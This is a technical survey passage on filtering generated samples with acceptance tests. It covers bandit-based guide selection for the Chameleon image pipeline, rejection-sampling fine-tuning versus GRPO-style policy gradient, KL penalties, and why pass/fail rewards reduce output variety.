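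Suppose that, for one target group, changing race has led to 9 passes in 12 attempts, changing age group has led to 2 in 4, and the bandit has never tried changing gender. The scores depend on a:

| Attribute to change | Record | Estimate | Score, a = 0.5 | Score, a = 1 | Score, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 9 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Age group | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
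| Gender | Untried | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a = 1, the bandit tries changing gender. If the image passes, that arm's score rises to 1.21 and the bandit chooses it again. If the image fails, the score drops to 0.71 and the bandit returns to changing race. With a = 0.5, the bandit keeps changing race and may never test whether changing gender works better. Li and colleagues' formula gives a value of about 2.4 for a at 95% confidence, but they note that this may be larger than necessary and that tuning a can give better results.

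A larger a does not guarantee much variety. With a = 1, an arm that passes 90% of the time stays ahead of an untried one for about 80 attempts. During those attempts, every guide for the group differs from the target in the same attribute, even if another attribute would have done equally well and supplied different backgrounds.

The table also can't share evidence between groups, so success with Asian women has no effect on the scores for Asian men. Li and colleagues described their visitors by features so that clicks from one person would inform the choices for similar people. Chameleon could do something similar by giving gender, race and age group separate entries in the context. Hu et al., in *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit*, use a bandit to choose which generative model should answer each prompt, and predict each model's score on new prompts.

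Sharing matters most when there are few images. Erfanian and colleagues tested their strategies on 16 groups with three attributes, or 48 cells. They generated 831 images across ten settings, one with no guide and nine that combined three guide strategies with three masks. An even split would give each setting about 83 images, or fewer than two per cell. Even a bandit that carried its counts over from one mask to the next would have ended with only about five attempts per cell.

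### The guide-selection experiment

These are the 831 images that the 27 raters judged. The acceptance rates below, with ν = 0.3 for the outlier test, are averages over the three masks:

| Guide strategy | Quality test, α = 0.1 | Quality test, α = 0.4 | Outlier test, linear | Outlier test, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Similar-tuple | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
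| LinUCB | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Choosing guides with LinUCB instead of at random raised acceptance by the quality test, especially at the strict setting, but lowered it by the outlier test. Erfanian and colleagues prefer LinUCB because it did best with the human raters and its outlier rates were still acceptable.

The fall in outlier acceptance is more likely due to restricting guides to groups close to the target than to the bandit's learning. LinUCB and the similar-tuple strategy share this restriction and have almost the same outlier rates, although the similar-tuple strategy learns nothing. LinUCB could not have corrected the problem by switching to random guides, because that was not one of its arms.

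The gain in quality is harder to explain. At α = 0.4, LinUCB's rate was 17 points above that of similar-tuple, a gap too large to be chance if each strategy had about 250 images. But with so few attempts per cell, the bandit had little data to learn from. The two strategies also differ in other ways, such as how far a guide's age may be from the target's and how often large groups supply the guide. The experiment did not include a strategy that changed one randomly chosen attribute, which would have shown how much the learning contributed.

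LinUCB's images also passed the strict quality test more often than real photographs would. At α = 0.4, a typical real photograph would pass at most about 80% of the time, depending on the number of raters. LinUCB's images passed 88% of the time on average and 96% with the rectangular mask. The outlier rate fell to 58% with the RBF kernel, compared with about 70% for real images.

The bandit's reward depends on passing both tests, and the published rates are for each test separately. Multiplying them gives a rough joint rate, assuming that an image's result on one test is unrelated to its result on the other. This is a calculation from the published averages, using the RBF kernel, and not a result that Erfanian and colleagues report:

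| Guide strategy | Both tests, α = 0.1 | Both tests, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Random | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Similar-tuple | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| LinUCB | 0.53 | 0.51 |

At the lenient setting, random guides do about as well as the bandit. At the strict setting the bandit is 7 points ahead, but with about 250 images per strategy, that gap could be due to chance. The comparison also assumes independence. Without that assumption, the published rates at α = 0.4 would allow a true joint rate anywhere from 0.46 to 0.58 for LinUCB, and from 0.33 to 0.64 for random guides.

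The mask also affects the joint rate. With random guides and α = 0.1, the estimated rate is 0.51 for the accurate mask and 0.60 for the moderate one. This difference is larger than the one between random guides and LinUCB. The bandit doesn't choose the mask, although a developer could add masks as arms.

### What one joint bit hides

A single reward for passing both tests suits a developer who only wants accepted images in as few attempts as possible. An arm whose images pass both tests at a rate of 0.5 needs two attempts per accepted image on average, and one with a rate of 0.25 needs four, whichever test causes the failures.

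But the joint result doesn't show which test an image failed. Suppose changing race gives images that pass the quality test 95% of the time and the outlier test 55% of the time, while changing age group gives rates of 75% and 70%. If the results are independent, both arms have a joint rate of about 0.52, so the bandit has no basis for choosing between them. A developer who could see all four rates might try a tighter mask for the images made by changing race and a looser one for the others. Keeping the original ratings and outlier scores also makes it easy to recalculate the rewards if the developer later changes a threshold, which is impossible from the joint result alone.

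The joint reward also gives the bandit a reason to push the outlier pass rate above the 70% or so that real images reach.

### Separate rewards for each test

One alternative is to give each test its own reward and add the rewards together, perhaps with different weights. Ordinary bandit algorithms can handle this sum, and *UCB-min* (2026) recommends this approach when the desired trade-off is known in advance. *Are Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits Harder than Single-objective Bandits?* (2026) warns that merging rewards can obscure their structure and that the result depends heavily on how they are merged.

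Summing the rewards from the two tests can even favour the arm that produces fewer accepted images. An arm that always passes the quality test and passes the outlier test 30% of the time earns an average reward of 1.3, while an arm that passes each test 60% of the time earns only 1.2. But the pipeline discards every image that fails either test, so it accepts 30% of the first arm's images and, if the tests are independent, 36% of the second's.

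Another approach keeps the rewards separate and looks for arms that no other arm dominates. One arm dominates another if it is better on at least one test and no worse on the other. *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017) describes a method that computes an upper confidence score for each arm on each objective, estimates which arms are undominated, and picks one of them at random.

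With α = 0.4 and the RBF kernel, this method would rule out only one of the four guide strategies, using no guide, which LinUCB dominates. Random guides stay in because of their outlier rate. Similar-tuple stays in because its outlier rate is one point above LinUCB's, a difference that could easily be noise. The method doesn't set a trade-off between the tests, so the developer still has to choose one.

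### A constraint on one test

A developer can also reward the bandit for passes on one test and limit failures on the other. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies bandits that receive a reward and a cost after every choice, and must maximise the reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit in each round. For Chameleon, the reward could be 1 when an image passes the quality test, and the cost could be 1 when it fails the outlier test.

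This fits the purpose of the outlier test better than a joint reward does. If the maximum failure rate is 35%, the bandit gains nothing by reducing failures from 30% to zero. But the maximum doesn't prevent the rate from falling to zero, so a developer who wants it to match the rate for real images would also need to set a minimum.

The method assumes the highest plausible reward for each arm, as LinUCB does, but also the highest plausible cost. It can therefore rule out an arm with little evidence even when that arm's reward might be high. The algorithm needs at least one arm whose cost is already known to be below the limit, so that it has an arm to choose at the start. Random guides would be a natural choice for Chameleon, since about 31% of their images failed the RBF test.

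The best policy may mix arms. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with one constraint, there is always a best policy that uses at most two arms. Suppose the only arms were random guides and the guides that LinUCB chose, with the pass rates from the experiment at α = 0.4. LinUCB's guides have the higher quality rate, 0.88 against 0.64, but 42% of their images fail the outlier test. To keep failures within a limit of 35%, the policy could use LinUCB's guides for 36% of images and random guides for the rest, which would give a quality rate of about 0.73.

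*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) uses a stricter rule that would forbid that mixture. It limits the expected cost of each chosen action, so each action has to be acceptable by itself. Only random guides would qualify, and the quality rate would stay at 0.64.

Learning under a constraint can also take many samples, especially when the known safe arm's cost is close to the limit. In the main theorem of Pacchiano and colleagues, the margin for uncertainty about reward is (2 + g)/g times the margin for cost, where g is the gap between the limit and the safe arm's cost. With a limit of 0.35 and a cost of 0.31, the factor is 51. A bandit with a margin that wide would still be exploring long after 83 images. A looser limit would help, as would measuring the pass rates in advance and choosing the mixture by hand.

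### The same choice when training a generator

Developers who train a generator on several tests also have to decide whether to combine the rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual way of adding them together loses information in GRPO, a training method that generates several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the differences.

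Suppose two answers are each checked by two pass/fail tests, and the first answer fails both. If the second answer passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1. If it passes both, the totals are 0 and 2. After scaling, the training signals are −0.71 and 0.71 in either case, so the second answer gets the same signal whether it passes one test or two. Liu and colleagues scale the reward for each test separately and then add the results, which doubles the signals for totals of 0 and 2 to −1.41 and 1.41. With this change, two answers that each pass a different test still get the same signal.

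In an experiment on calling software tools, separate scaling raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 30.2% to 32.8%. The share of answers in the correct format rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

A harder problem appeared when one test was much easier to pass than the other. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and within 4,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The smallest model learned to meet the length limit within about 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Halving the weight on the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model's answers exceeded the limit.

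They had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. The total reward is then a joint bit, like Chameleon's reward, plus a separate reward for correctness. An answer gets 2 if it is correct and short, 1 if it is correct but long, and 0 if it is wrong. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A bandit could use the same design if one test mattered more than the other.

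Rewards for image generators show similar conflicts. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that training the generator FLUX.1-dev only on a human preference score reduced its faithfulness to the prompt by 1.1%, and training it only on faithfulness reduced the preference score by 2.5%. Training on both rewards, each scaled separately, raised faithfulness by 10.5% and preference by 3.5%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also scales each reward separately, and adds a veto to stop the generator from gaming them.

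### Effects on classifiers trained with the accepted images

A high acceptance rate is only useful if the accepted images help with some task. Erfanian and colleagues trained a classifier to predict race from FERET portraits, first on the original dataset and then with the addition of the 231 accepted images from the run described earlier. The tests used only real photographs. They also tried two standard remedies for unbalanced data. Reweighing gives examples from small groups more weight in training, and SMOTE creates new examples close to existing ones in the embedding space. The F1 scores were as follows:

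| Group | Original data | Reweighing | SMOTE | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Hispanic | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The score for Black faces more than doubled, with almost no loss overall. The gain came entirely from recall, the share of Black faces that the classifier identified, which rose from 13% to 74%. Precision, the share of its "Black" predictions that were correct, stayed at 40%. The classifier remained very poor on Hispanic faces. The image counts are also not quite consistent, since bringing the three groups up to the stated minimum of 100 would take 172 images, not 231.

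Animal-10, a collection of about 26,000 animal photographs, allowed a more demanding comparison. Four of its ten categories were small, and Erfanian and colleagues enlarged them once with accepted images and once with additional real photographs:

| Category | F1, original data | F1, with Chameleon's images | F1, with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Sheep | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
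| Cat | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Elephant | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

They describe the differences between synthetic and real images as less than 5%, which is true for cows and cats, but the gap is 7 points for sheep and 15 for elephants. In those two categories, synthetic images improved the classifier only about 40% as much as real ones did. With synthetic sheep, the classifier found more of the real sheep than with additional photographs (45% against 39%), but it mislabelled many more animals as sheep, so its precision was 33% instead of 54%.

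These comparisons support adding generated images to small groups. They don't show how much the tests or the bandit contributed, because no classifier was trained on unfiltered images or on images made with random guides.

Erfanian and colleagues also adapted Chameleon to text. They used GPT-4 to rewrite Twitter messages to express a different emotion, and added the results to the training data for an emotion classifier. The F1 score for each rare emotion rose at first, then began to fall once its synthetic messages outnumbered the real ones.

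Real examples mattered even in small numbers. The average F1 score for an emotion was about 0.60 when real messages expressing it made up 2% of the data, but about 0.10 when there were none and GPT-4 wrote every example without a real message to start from.

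## Training the generator on accepted samples

A bandit changes only what goes into the generator. If images of some group fail 95% of the time whichever guide the bandit picks, it can do little about this. The alternative is to use the test results to change the generator's weights, the numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each sample. Most research on this concerns language models, where the input is a prompt, the sample is an answer, and the acceptance test is often a program that compares the answer with a known solution.

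### Fine-tuning on the samples that pass

The simplest procedure treats accepted samples as ordinary training examples:

1. Draw n answers to each prompt from the generator.
2. Test every answer and discard those that fail.
3. Adjust the weights to maximise the sum of ln π(x) over the accepted answers, where π(x) is the probability of answer x under the generator in training.

Training the generator on accepted samples is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. Rejected answers use computing time but have no other effect. If all n answers to a prompt pass, the generator trains on all of them, and if none pass, the prompt drops out of the training data.

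STaR (2022), an early version of this method, trained a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, note that STaR generated one answer per question and restarted from the original model in every round. For difficult questions, it included the correct answer in the prompt so that the model could reason towards it. ReST and RAFT, both from 2023, instead alternate between sampling from the latest version of the generator and training on the results. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as keeping the top-ranked answer to each prompt. With pass/fail scores, this rule needs an extra check, because the top-ranked answer is a failure when every answer fails.

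RFT is still a common step in larger training recipes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's developers started with a small set of curated examples, used reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then used reinforcement learning again. The accepted samples can also come from a different model. *Marathoner* (2026) used the large model Kimi K3 to attempt 53,000 tasks with three different agent programs. Each program produced between 13,000 and 14,200 successful attempts, about one for every four tasks, which were then used to train the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Some developers don't filter for correctness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports one phase of fine-tuning on all the generated attempts.

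### Policy gradient, with and without a penalty

Policy gradient methods move the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward, which for a 0/1 reward is the acceptance rate. The simplest is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992:

1. Draw answers from the current generator.
2. Test each answer and give it a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. Move the weights a small step along the average of r × ∇ln π(x), where ∇ln π(x) is the direction that increases ln π(x) fastest.
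4. Repeat with fresh answers from the updated generator.

A rejected answer contributes nothing in step 3, and an accepted one contributes the same as it would in fine-tuning. So one step of REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward is the same as one step of fine-tuning on accepted samples from the current generator. Unlike fine-tuning, REINFORCE draws new samples after every step.

Most current methods subtract a baseline from the reward, usually the average reward for the same prompt, to make the training updates less noisy. Rejected answers then get a negative weight, so training lowers their probability. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If two answers out of eight pass, each accepted answer gets a weight of 1.62 and each rejected one −0.54. If seven pass, the weights are 0.35 and −2.47, so the rarer outcome gets a weight larger in magnitude. If all eight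 pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the weights are zero.

Groups in which every sample gets the same reward can use up much of the sampling budget. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small language model with GRPO for 300 steps on counting problems of mixed difficulty. Early on, over the first 25 steps, 26–29% of groups had eight identical rewards. By the final 25 steps, that share had grown to 61–70%.

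The reward values for pass and fail also matter. Xiong and colleagues used 1 and −1 with plain REINFORCE, which had no baseline. If every answer to a prompt fails under that scheme, training lowers the probability of all of them and has no accepted answer to reinforce. Removing these prompts improved REINFORCE more than any other single change they tried, while removing the prompts where every answer passed did little. They conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because all-fail prompts do not affect its updates. With rewards of 1 and 0, these prompts would not have affected plain REINFORCE either.

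The third procedure adds a KL penalty to keep the generator close to where it started. If q is the base generator, each answer's reward becomes

r − β ln(π(x)/q(x)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses reward if the trained generator produces it more often than the base generator did. The average of ln(π(x)/q(x)) over the generator's own answers is KL(π, q), so the procedure maximises the acceptance rate minus β × KL(π, q).

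| Procedure | Rejected answers | All answers to a prompt pass | No answer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on accepted samples | No effect | Raises the probability of all | No effect |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0 | No effect | Raises the probability of all | No effect |
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and −1 | Lowers their probability | Raises the probability of all | Lowers the probability of all |
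| GRPO | Lowers their probability | No effect | No effect |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | Lowers their probability | Only the penalty acts | Only the penalty acts |

With any of these procedures, the generator can't learn what a passing answer looks like from a prompt where every sample fails. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, find that success depends on whether the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. If a generator passes 1% of the time, eight samples will all fail 92% of the time. Drawing more samples helps but doesn't always produce a pass. Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each of 100 prompts for fine-tuning, and five prompts still had no correct answer.

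### The filtered distribution

If the only aim is to pass the test, many generators are equally good. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, and the base generator gives one of them 20% of the time and the other 5%, so its acceptance rate, A, is 0.25. Training might lead to any of the following distributions, listed with their KL divergence from the base generator in nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

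| Distribution | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | KL from the base generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Softened, β about 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Filtered | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Always the common answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Always the rare answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 |

The last three all earn the maximum average reward of 1, so a reward for passing gives no reason to prefer one over another. The filtered distribution is the only one of the three that keeps the base generator's four-to-one ratio between the correct answers. In symbols, it is

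f(x) = q(x)/A if x passes, and 0 otherwise.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other always-passing distribution is closer to the base generator. Let g be any distribution that produces only passing samples. For each of those samples, q(x) equals A f(x), so

KL(g, q) = Σ g(x) ln(g(x)/(A f(x))) = KL(g, f) + ln(1/A).

The last term is the same for every g. KL(g, f) is never negative, and it is zero only if g is the filtered distribution, so that distribution gives the lowest total, ln(1/A), or −ln A. In the example, this minimum is 1.39 nats. Always giving the common answer adds another 0.22 nats because it never produces the rare one.

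The KL divergence of the accepted samples from the base generator depends only on the acceptance rate, whatever the test checks. It is 0.69 nats when the test accepts half the samples and 4.6 nats when it accepts 1%. For the street photographs, where the quality test passed 75% of the images, it is 0.29 nats. The 0.04 nats given earlier covers only the change in the shares of day, dusk and night scenes. The other 0.25 comes from the images that the test removes within each kind of scene.

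### How β sets the pass rate

With a KL penalty, the best distribution is a softened version of the filtered one. Write λ for 1/β. Starting from the base generator, multiply the probability of every passing sample by e^λ, leave the failing samples alone, and rescale so that the total is 1. The total before rescaling is 1 − A + A e^λ, so the pass rate, μ, is

μ = A e^λ / (1 − A + A e^λ).

The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. The best distribution under the penalty has the base generator's odds multiplied by e^λ. Solving for λ gives the penalty needed for a chosen pass rate:

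λ = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A).

The KL divergence from the base generator is then

KL cost = μ ln(μ/A) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − A)),

and no other distribution with the same pass rate has a lower cost.

Take A = 0.25 again, with a target of 0.9. The odds have to rise from 1/3 to 9, a factor of 27. So λ is ln 27, or 3.30, and β is about 0.30. The cost is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.75), which is 0.95 nats. Other targets work the same way:

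| Pass rate, μ | Factor on the odds, e^λ | β | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (base) | 1 | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 297 | 0.18 | 1.32 |
| 1 (filtered) | Infinite | 0 | 1.39 |

The first 25 points of improvement cost 0.14 nats, and the last 10 cost 0.43.

The same β produces very different pass rates in different generators. At β = 0.30, a generator that starts with a 1% pass rate would reach 22%, one that starts at 25% would reach 90%, and one that starts at 75% would reach 99%. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the base generator passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Two experiments with the same β are therefore hard to compare unless their base generators are equally good. Dymetman suggests choosing a target pass rate instead, estimating A from a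 batch of base samples, and calculating β from the two. Within a single experiment, A also differs between prompts, so using one β for all of them leaves the hard prompts with much lower pass rates than the easy ones.

The scale of the reward also matters. Rewards of 1 and −1 double the gap between pass and fail, so the factor on the odds becomes e^(2/β). GRPO also widens the gap by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, and the amount changes during training. At a pass rate of 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the gap grows from 1 to 2.3, and at a pass rate of 0.9 it grows to 3.3. Mroueh (2025) analysed this version in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and showed that over repeated updates the pass rate converges to a fixed value, always above the base generator's.

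The formula gives the best distribution under the penalty, but training can end far from it. In the theorem-proving experiment of Kruszewski and colleagues, the base model proved unseen theorems in 55.3% of attempts. They trained it for 200 steps with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000, which in theory would raise a theorem's success rate from 1% to 99.6%. With this penalty, the measured success rate reached only 60.7%, compared with 70.0% without a penalty, so the penalty slowed the improvement.

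### Forward and reverse KL

Fine-tuning and penalised policy gradient both move the generator towards the filtered distribution, but they minimise different divergences. For fine-tuning, the relevant one is the forward KL, with the filtered distribution f as the target:

KL(f, π) = Σ f(x) ln f(x) − Σ f(x) ln π(x).

Training can't change the first sum, which doesn't involve π. The second sum is the average of ln π(x) over samples from f, and accepted samples from the base generator are samples from f. So maximising their log-probability, as fine-tuning does, minimises the forward KL to the filtered distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this for samples that come from the base generator. They add that the generator can overfit a finite pool of samples, learning those particular samples too closely.

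The result holds for each prompt separately. If a pipeline keeps every accepted answer, each prompt counts in proportion to its acceptance rate, and easy prompts dominate. In Chaudhry's mixed set, 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers (7%). Capping the number of answers per prompt reduces this imbalance. In *Zephyrus-R1*, Yu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about weather data and kept at most two accepted attempts per question. But they preferred attempts with fewer errors, fewer steps and shorter text, so their target was no longer quite the filtered distribution. Choosing the two accepted attempts at random would have avoided this shift.

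The target of fine-tuning also depends on which model produces the samples. If a larger model produces them, as in *Marathoner*, fine-tuning moves the generator toward the distribution of that model's accepted samples. If the latest version of the generator produces them, the target changes every round.

For penalised policy gradient, let s be the softened distribution from the previous section and Z its total before rescaling, so that ln s(x) = ln q(x) + λr(x) − ln Z. Putting this into the definition of KL(π, s) and multiplying by β gives

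(pass rate of π) − β KL(π, q) = β ln Z − β KL(π, s).

The algorithm maximises the left side, the penalised reward. The β ln Z term on the right doesn't depend on π, so this is the same as minimising KL(π, s), the reverse KL to the softened distribution.

The softening is necessary because the reverse KL to the filtered distribution itself, KL(s, f), is infinite for any generator that can fail the acceptance test. Practically every language model can fail, because it gives each possible answer at least a tiny probability. The forward KL, KL(f, s), is finite. It equals −ln μ, where μ is the pass rate, or 0.11 nats at a pass rate of 0.9.

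If the generator could represent any distribution and training found the optimum, both methods would end up close to the filtered distribution when β is small. In practice, generators only approximate that distribution. Reverse KL penalizes them less than forward KL does for missing parts of it, which is one reason policy gradient tends to reduce variety.

### Comparisons of the two methods

Xiong and colleagues, Chaudhry, and Yu and colleagues all compared fine-tuning on accepted samples with policy gradient. The table gives their results on held-out problems, as percentages:

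| Task and model | Base model | Fine-tuning on accepted samples | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| Counting, Qwen3-4B-Base | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Weather questions, Qwen3.5-4B | 39.4 | 49.8 | 57.2 |
| Weather questions, Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8 | 67.5 | 68.7 |

Policy gradient scored higher each time, by about 1 to 9 points. On the mathematics problems, a correction to RAFT closed most of the gap. In each round, RAFT takes several training steps on one batch of samples, so by the later steps the samples come from a slightly outdated generator. Xiong and colleagues reweighted the samples to account for this and limited the size of the weights, which raised the score from 52.3% to 56.1%. The corrected version learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute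 the slowdown to a loss of variety.

Chaudhry designed the experiment to isolate the effect of the training method. Fine-tuning and GRPO used the same test, the same 100 prompts and 19,200 sampled answers. Fine-tuning had the advantage of a search over nine settings for each set of prompts, while GRPO used one fixed recipe. The difference in accuracy came almost entirely from hard problems, where the base model scored 29.0%, fine-tuning scored 23% to 30% depending on the prompts, and GRPO scored 58.0% with the mixed prompts. The content of the test mattered. In two control runs, random rewards reduced overall accuracy to 47.7%, and rewarding any final answer, right or wrong, reduced it to 63.7%.

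Chaudhry tested whether the gap arises because GRPO ignores prompts where all answers pass or all fail, and so trains on a better selection of data. Fine-tuning only on the 73 prompts where the base model had mixed results gave 66.9% accuracy, slightly lower than fine-tuning on all 100, while GRPO on the same 73 reached 77.8%.

Fresh samples explain more of the gap. Fine-tuning in three rounds, each on new samples from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points between those two scores. The rest could come from GRPO's learning from failures, its 300 refreshes instead of three, or its higher learning rate, and the experiment can't separate these. Fresh samples may also be why Xiong and colleagues found a smaller gap, since they drew new samples in every round from a pool of about 860,000 problems. Chaudhry's fine-tuning also had no cap on answers per prompt, so it had little data on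 the hard problems, where GRPO gained most. The result covers one artificial task and one base model.

Yu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models before applying policy gradient. This gave 52.1% for the small model, which was worse than policy gradient alone, and 70.8% for the large model, the best result. They trained each version once and chose the best checkpoints using the same 125 questions that produced these scores, so differences of two or three points mean little.

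*HexIt* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a model that divides solid shapes into six-sided blocks. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts improved the model, but every policy gradient method made the same starting model worse. GRPO and a related method, PPO, collapsed when they ran for 1,000 updates on each batch of 1,024 attempts. Reusing a batch that much is risky because the samples soon stop representing the current generator, and Chaudhry's GRPO made only one update per batch. But reuse can't be the whole explanation. When a safeguard ended each round after 20 updates because the model had moved too far, the model still lost between a third and more than half of its successes over three rounds.

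## Why pass/fail training reduces variety

As the previous section showed, a generator that repeats one passing sample earns the same average reward as a generator that produces every passing sample in proportion. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, because the reward has infinitely many best solutions. A graded reward would not help, because if one sample scores slightly higher than all the others, the only best solution is to produce that sample every time.

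Giving every passing answer the same reward doesn't by itself explain why variety falls. If training raised the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, the generator would end up at the filtered distribution, and the ratios between passing answers wouldn't change. Policy gradient instead raises their probabilities by different factors, which changes those ratios.

### How a small lead grows

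In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trace the loss of variety to the way training samples its own data. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. Each time a passing answer appears in a batch, the update raises its score by the same amount. Common passing answers appear more often, so their scores rise faster and they become even more common.

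The earlier example with two correct answers shows how strong this effect is. The figures below follow the average REINFORCE update, without sampling noise, and treat all wrong answers as one option. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change how fast the probabilities move, but they would pass through the same values.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | Ratio of common to rare |
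|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base generator | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 4 |
| When the pass rate reaches 90% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 16 |
| When the pass rate reaches 99% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 51 |
| Filtered distribution | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 4 |

The test never marks the rare answer wrong, yet the trained generator ends up producing it less often than the base generator did.

Pass/fail training can reduce variety even when all correct answers start out equally likely, because one will turn up more often by luck. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy generator with three correct outputs and found that GRPO collapsed onto whichever one got ahead. Once an answer becomes rare, it has little chance to recover because it is seldom sampled. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 2% appears in only 15% of batches, and one with a probability of 0.1% in fewer than 1%. Lochab and colleagues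 call this stage irreversible, which may be too strong for a real language model. All of its answers share the same weights, so training on other prompts could bring a lost answer back, although the reward doesn't encourage this.

### What a KL penalty can and can't fix

A pass/fail reward gives the same score to every distribution that produces only passing outputs. Adding a KL penalty favors the one closest to the original model. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the best distribution approaches the filtered distribution, which is the original model's distribution restricted to passing outputs. Dymetman argues that this helps only if the model can represent the filtered distribution, and that language models often can't.

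Language models write one token at a time. Repeating a single passing answer is easy, since the model only has to make one token very likely at each position. Matching the filtered distribution is much harder, because at every branching point, each token's probability has to reflect how likely its continuations are to pass. For some simple tests, researchers have proved that no model of this kind can match that distribution.

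When the ideal is out of reach, training has to settle for something else. Of two generators, the penalised objective gives the second a higher score if

(pass rate of second − pass rate of first) > β × (KL(second, q) − KL(first, q)),

where q is the base generator. As β shrinks, so does the right side, and eventually any advantage in pass rate is enough.

Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. In the filtered distribution, the passing outputs have probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One candidate keeps those proportions and passes 93% of the time. A second puts 88% of its probability on a single output and passes 98% of the time. Based on the probabilities in the example, the second candidate's KL divergence from the base generator is 0.78 nats larger than the first's, so the second candidate scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064 (0.05/0.78).

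### The bigram example

The same thing happens during training in a slightly larger example. The generator produces sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. About 35% of the base generator's sequences pass.

The model being trained is a bigram model, so each token's probabilities depend only on the token before it. Because the third token can't depend directly on the first, the model can't represent the filtered distribution, in which the two always match. Dymetman trained it at several values of λ = 1/β. Entropy, which measures how spread out the results are, is zero for a single repeated sequence and about 2.0 nats for the filtered distribution.

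| λ | β | Most likely sequences | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences | 2.52 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 000 (97%) | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) | 0.04 |

At λ = 5, 97% of the probability is on three sequences, and at λ = 10, 97% is on one. The pass rate rises to nearly 100%, but the resulting distribution is far from the filtered one. The total variation distance between them, which is how much probability would have to move to turn one into the other, ends near 0.67, although Dymetman found a bigram model with a distance of only 0.37. Eight random base generators all showed the same pattern.

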